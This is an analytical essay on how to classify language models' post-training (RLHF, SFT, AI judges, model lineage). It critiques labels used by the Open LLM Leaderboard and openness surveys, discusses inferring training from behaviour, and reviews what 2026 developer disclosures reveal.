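All eight models follow instructions to some extent, but only text-davinci-003 clearly fits the narrow definition of RLHF. The Constitutional AI model fits it for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. Text-davinci-002 was trained with the same optimiser as T0 and the same source of judgements as text-davinci-003, so any single label would group it with one and hide what it shares with the other.

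"None" means that no judgements of model outputs went into the training data. If researchers used such judgements to choose the final version of a model, as they did for LIMA, the entry should include that fact.

### Teachers and judges that learned from people

Alpaca and the Self-Instruct version of GPT-3 differ only in which models they came from, and this difference matters for some claims but not others. Alpaca can be a counterexample to the claim that a behaviour requires a reinforcement learning stage in the model's own training, but not to the claim that the behaviour requires human feedback at some point. This is because the model that generated Alpaca's training data was itself trained with human feedback.

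Naming a model's teachers and saying what each contributed is more informative than classifying the model by whether it had any human feedback, however remote. Under that rule, a model has human feedback if people judged outputs for its training or for the training of any model in its lineage. Alpaca and Zephyr count, while T0 and the Self-Instruct version of GPT-3 do not. The rule is consistent, but it separates recent models poorly. Developers now pretrain on synthetic text, so a new base model might count before post-training begins. The rule also treats a teacher that wrote every response the same as one that wrote a few.

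Zephyr is harder to classify because its judge had learned from human preferences. Chan and colleagues say that a language model that replaces human judges has already been preference-tuned. This is often true, but the judge in the 2022 Constitutional AI experiment was normally a base model.

Zephyr's judgements entry should be GPT-4, and GPT-4's own training belongs under lineage. Zephyr could reasonably be called an indirect RLHF model, since RLHF also uses a model in place of people to score responses during reinforcement learning. But the two differ in who supplied the preference labels. OpenAI's labelers ranked responses specifically to train the reward model, whereas Zephyr's ratings came from GPT-4 and depended on the criteria in its prompt and everything else it had learned. Rewriting the prompt could change those ratings without any new human judgement.

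### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models by their benchmark scores and sorted them by type. Hugging Face's *FAQ* lists five types: pretrained, continuously pretrained, fine-tuned, "IFT/RLHF/Chat" (IFT stands for instruction finetuning), and merges of several models. Hugging Face says the types reflect training stages and methods so that comparisons are fair, and it recommends using the leaderboard to compare models of the same type. The "IFT/RLHF/Chat" type would put Alpaca, Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat together, although Alpaca was trained without preference judgements, Zephyr with judgements from GPT-4, and Llama 2-Chat with judgements from people.

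The leaderboard once had finer categories. In a discussion titled *Re-labelling models to separate different kinds of fine-tuning*, clefourrier, who helped run the leaderboard, asked for volunteers to separate instruction-tuned models from other finetuned ones. A volunteer kept the existing "pretrained" and "RL" labels and sorted the remaining models by their model cards, the description pages that developers write. The volunteer labelled a model "instruction-tuned" if its card mentioned following instructions and "fine-tuned" otherwise. This method was quick and consistent, but it classified a model's training by what the developer said about its behaviour.

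Another participant proposed a category for dialogue, arguing that RLHF almost always meant a chat model. They knew of no one who had used RLHF for anything else, though OpenAI had used it in 2020 to train models to summarise Reddit posts.

The later, broader category may be less misleading. In *Update model types*, a discussion about another leaderboard, a commenter suggested moving "RL-tuned" models into a category for "chat models (RLHF, DPO, IFT, ...)". A maintainer replied that some model cards didn't contain enough information to tell whether a model was finetuned, RL-tuned or continuously pretrained, and asked how to choose when a model fitted several categories. A broad label avoids false precision in such cases, as do the four entries, since an entry can be "unknown" or list several methods.

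The Open LLM Leaderboard does record part of the lineage. Its data on OpenChat 3.5, for example, names Mistral 7B as the base model.

### Openness surveys

Surveys of openness have to divide training into parts to record what developers have published. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, scored 15 open projects on 13 features, including the availability of "RLHF data" and "RLHF weights". They defined their target systems as large language models with RLHF.

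One of the two projects at the top of the survey's list was built on BLOOMZ and mT0, which BigScience had finetuned on existing tasks written as prompts. These models belong with T0 because their training used no human judgements of model outputs. The other project, Open Assistant, had collected human rankings. The survey showed that both projects were unusually open, but grouping them in one category obscured the fact that only one had human feedback to publish.

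Liesenfeld and colleagues noticed that synthetic data didn't fit their definition. They wrote that datasets such as Self-Instruct draw on the human labour "encoded in source models", which is a point about lineage. But they described this as synthetic data for reinforcement learning, although Self-Instruct uses only SFT. They also called RLHF arguably the biggest contributor to instruction following, which is hard to defend given the experiments with SFT alone.

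The follow-up survey, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), covered 40 text generators and renamed the column "RL data". According to a caption, RL may mean RLHF or any other finetuning intended to produce instruction following. The column scores BLOOMZ on its collection of task prompts and Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons of paired responses. BLOOMZ's developers published their data and Meta did not, so the scores are correct, but the column groups BLOOMZ's demonstrations with Llama 2's human judgements.

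Their work continues in the European Open Source AI Index, which by August 2025 had replaced the column with "End User Model Data", covering all the data used to train the model that people interact with. The new name no longer implies reinforcement learning, but the index still gives a single score for demonstrations, preferences and any other post-training data.

The index also gives a base model for each entry, though it uses the term loosely. In its August 2026 version, the "base model" of NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The overview lists LLaMA 7B as Alpaca's base model but omits Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003. For Qwen and Kimi K2.5, two well-known open-weight families, the base model is "unspecified".

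Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, argues that developers should disclose every dataset in a chain of finetuned models, and says many claim full openness while obscuring part of the chain. The index accepts any one of four disclosures: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A developer could therefore satisfy it by disclosing only the filtering method, without saying who judged the responses.

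### Inferring the training from behaviour

When developers disclose too little, researchers may try to work out the training from what a model does. How much they can learn depends on how often a behaviour $b$ appears under each kind of training:

$$\frac{P(\text{RLHF} \mid b)}{P(\text{other} \mid b)} = \frac{P(\text{RLHF})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{RLHF})}{P(b \mid \text{other})}.$$

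Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a post-trained model was trained with RLHF. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 99% of RLHF models and 95% of other post-trained models can follow a simple request. Seeing the model follow the request multiplies the odds of RLHF by 1.04, which raises the probability from 50% to 51%.

Refusals and a chat style are also weak evidence of how a model was trained. Models that imitated ChatGPT learned both through SFT, and URIAL produced the style from a base model without finetuning.

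In some cases, no test of a model's outputs could show how it was trained, even in principle. A student that perfectly imitated its teacher would give every response with the same probability as the teacher, so the last ratio in the formula would be 1 for any behaviour. Ideal filtering and a pass-or-fail reward with a very weak KL penalty would be almost as hard to tell apart. Real training is imperfect and may leave traces, but researchers would have to calibrate a test for them on models whose training they knew. When janus inferred RLHF from text-davinci-002's narrow outputs, no such models were available for comparison.

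Checkpoints are much more useful because researchers can use them to measure a behaviour before and after each training stage, as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Researchers can also find a more specific cause in released training data, as happened with one model's tendency to write about lighthouses.

Provenance tests look for evidence of a model's origins, which can help fill in the lineage and demonstrations entries. One kind compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same texts, since models that share a starting point tend to assign similar ones. Another gets a model to generate examples like those it was trained on. Researchers can also look for phrases learned from a teacher model, such as ChatGPT's old disclaimer about its knowledge cutoff, though a model could have picked up that phrase from web pages. These methods reveal much less about who judged the responses,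 because a preference label is not part of a response's text.

### How a wrong label distorts a study

The review by Chan and colleagues shows that using "language model" for both base and post-trained models can lead researchers to overgeneralize. It lists 23 representative studies of reasoning that tested base models, 12 of which tested only base models. All five of the listed studies that traced reasoning inside the network used only base models. In many of the studies, the researchers still drew conclusions about language models in general.

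To show the risk, they gave 13 base models two kinds of prompt:

- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," for which "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion.
- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," for which "Ann had lunch" is invalid, since Sam might have made dinner anyway.

They used 7,600 prompts of each kind, with different names and activities. Most of the models usually gave the expected continuation for both kinds. A simple rule produces both answers: pick the name that has appeared only once, then copy the words that followed it. Earlier research had found circuits in language models that carry out each of these steps. The results therefore don't by themselves show that language models reason correctly in one case and commit a well-known fallacy in the other.

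Chan and colleagues call the problem an "instruction-following confound", because a wrong answer from a base model might not be an attempt to answer. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of a set of problems but attempts only half of them, so it scores 40%. If finetuning makes it attempt every problem and changes nothing else, its score rises to 80%. Researchers who labelled the finetuned model "RLHF" might credit human feedback with doubling its reasoning ability, even though the whole gain came from attempting more problems, which SFT could also have taught it to do.

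Chan and colleagues didn't give the same prompts to post-trained versions of the models, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the invalid answers would disappear after post-training. They also define "instruct" broadly enough to include a base model trained only by reinforcement learning on correct answers. That works for their argument, which requires only a model that tries to answer, but it would be too broad for a claim about RLHF.

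### What developers disclosed in 2026

Two leading closed developers now publish summaries of their training data for the European Union. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) partly covers demonstrations and lineage. OpenAI and its vendors created data for a range of tasks, and professionals helped produce examples of knowledge work. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data, as did unnamed internal and third-party models, which may have written examples for instruction following. In the field for model dependencies, OpenAI states that Astra is not a finetune of an earlier model, which describes only where its weights started. Astra was also trained on the outputs of at least three earlier models, which OpenAI reports in the section on synthetic data.

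The summary doesn't mention preference data, judges or an optimiser. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra refers to improvements in "grading during reinforcement learning". This confirms that there was a reinforcement learning stage, but doesn't show whether people, models or programs did the grading.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives more detail about preference judgements and less about model lineage. It lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whose preferences. Users' explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, may also go into training. The summary describes the sources of synthetic data only as language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models.

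Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Human judgements therefore probably contributed to training, but the card doesn't say how much of the preference data came from people. It is reasonable to describe Claude as "trained partly with human feedback", but "trained with PPO on human preferences" would be a guess.

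The European Union's form has sections for web pages, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, but none for judges or training methods. A developer can therefore complete the form without providing those two of the four entries used to classify a model.

Open developers can make their models much easier to classify. Apertus 1.5 was released with data and checkpoints that let outsiders examine its post-training stages separately. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-Cascade 2 describes the rewards for individual stages, which readers need to know because a stage's name isn't enough to classify it. For example, the stage labeled RLHF in that report fits the narrow definition only if the Qwen model that scores the responses learned to do so from human preferences.

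### What to report before crediting RLHF

Before attributing a behaviour to RLHF, a paper should report at least the following:

- The exact version of the model and all four entries, with "unknown" wherever the developer has published nothing.
- Measurements of the behaviour immediately before and after the RLHF stage, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Comparing the finished model with its base model isn't enough, because SFT usually comes in between.
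- A control that matches the claim. To show that human judgement caused the behaviour, researchers should replace the human labels with a model's labels and keep the optimiser. To show that reinforcement learning caused it, they should keep the human judgements and replace the optimiser, for example by finetuning on the responses people preferred.
- The lineage of the control model as well. An SFT model that imitated ChatGPT is a poor example of what happens without human feedback.

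A paper with the before-and-after measurements but no control can attribute the behaviour to the RLHF stage as a whole, but not to the human judgements or the reinforcement learning separately. Outsiders usually can't get even those measurements for a closed model, because the developer releases only the finished version. They can still report what the model does, but should attribute it to that model or to its training as a whole.
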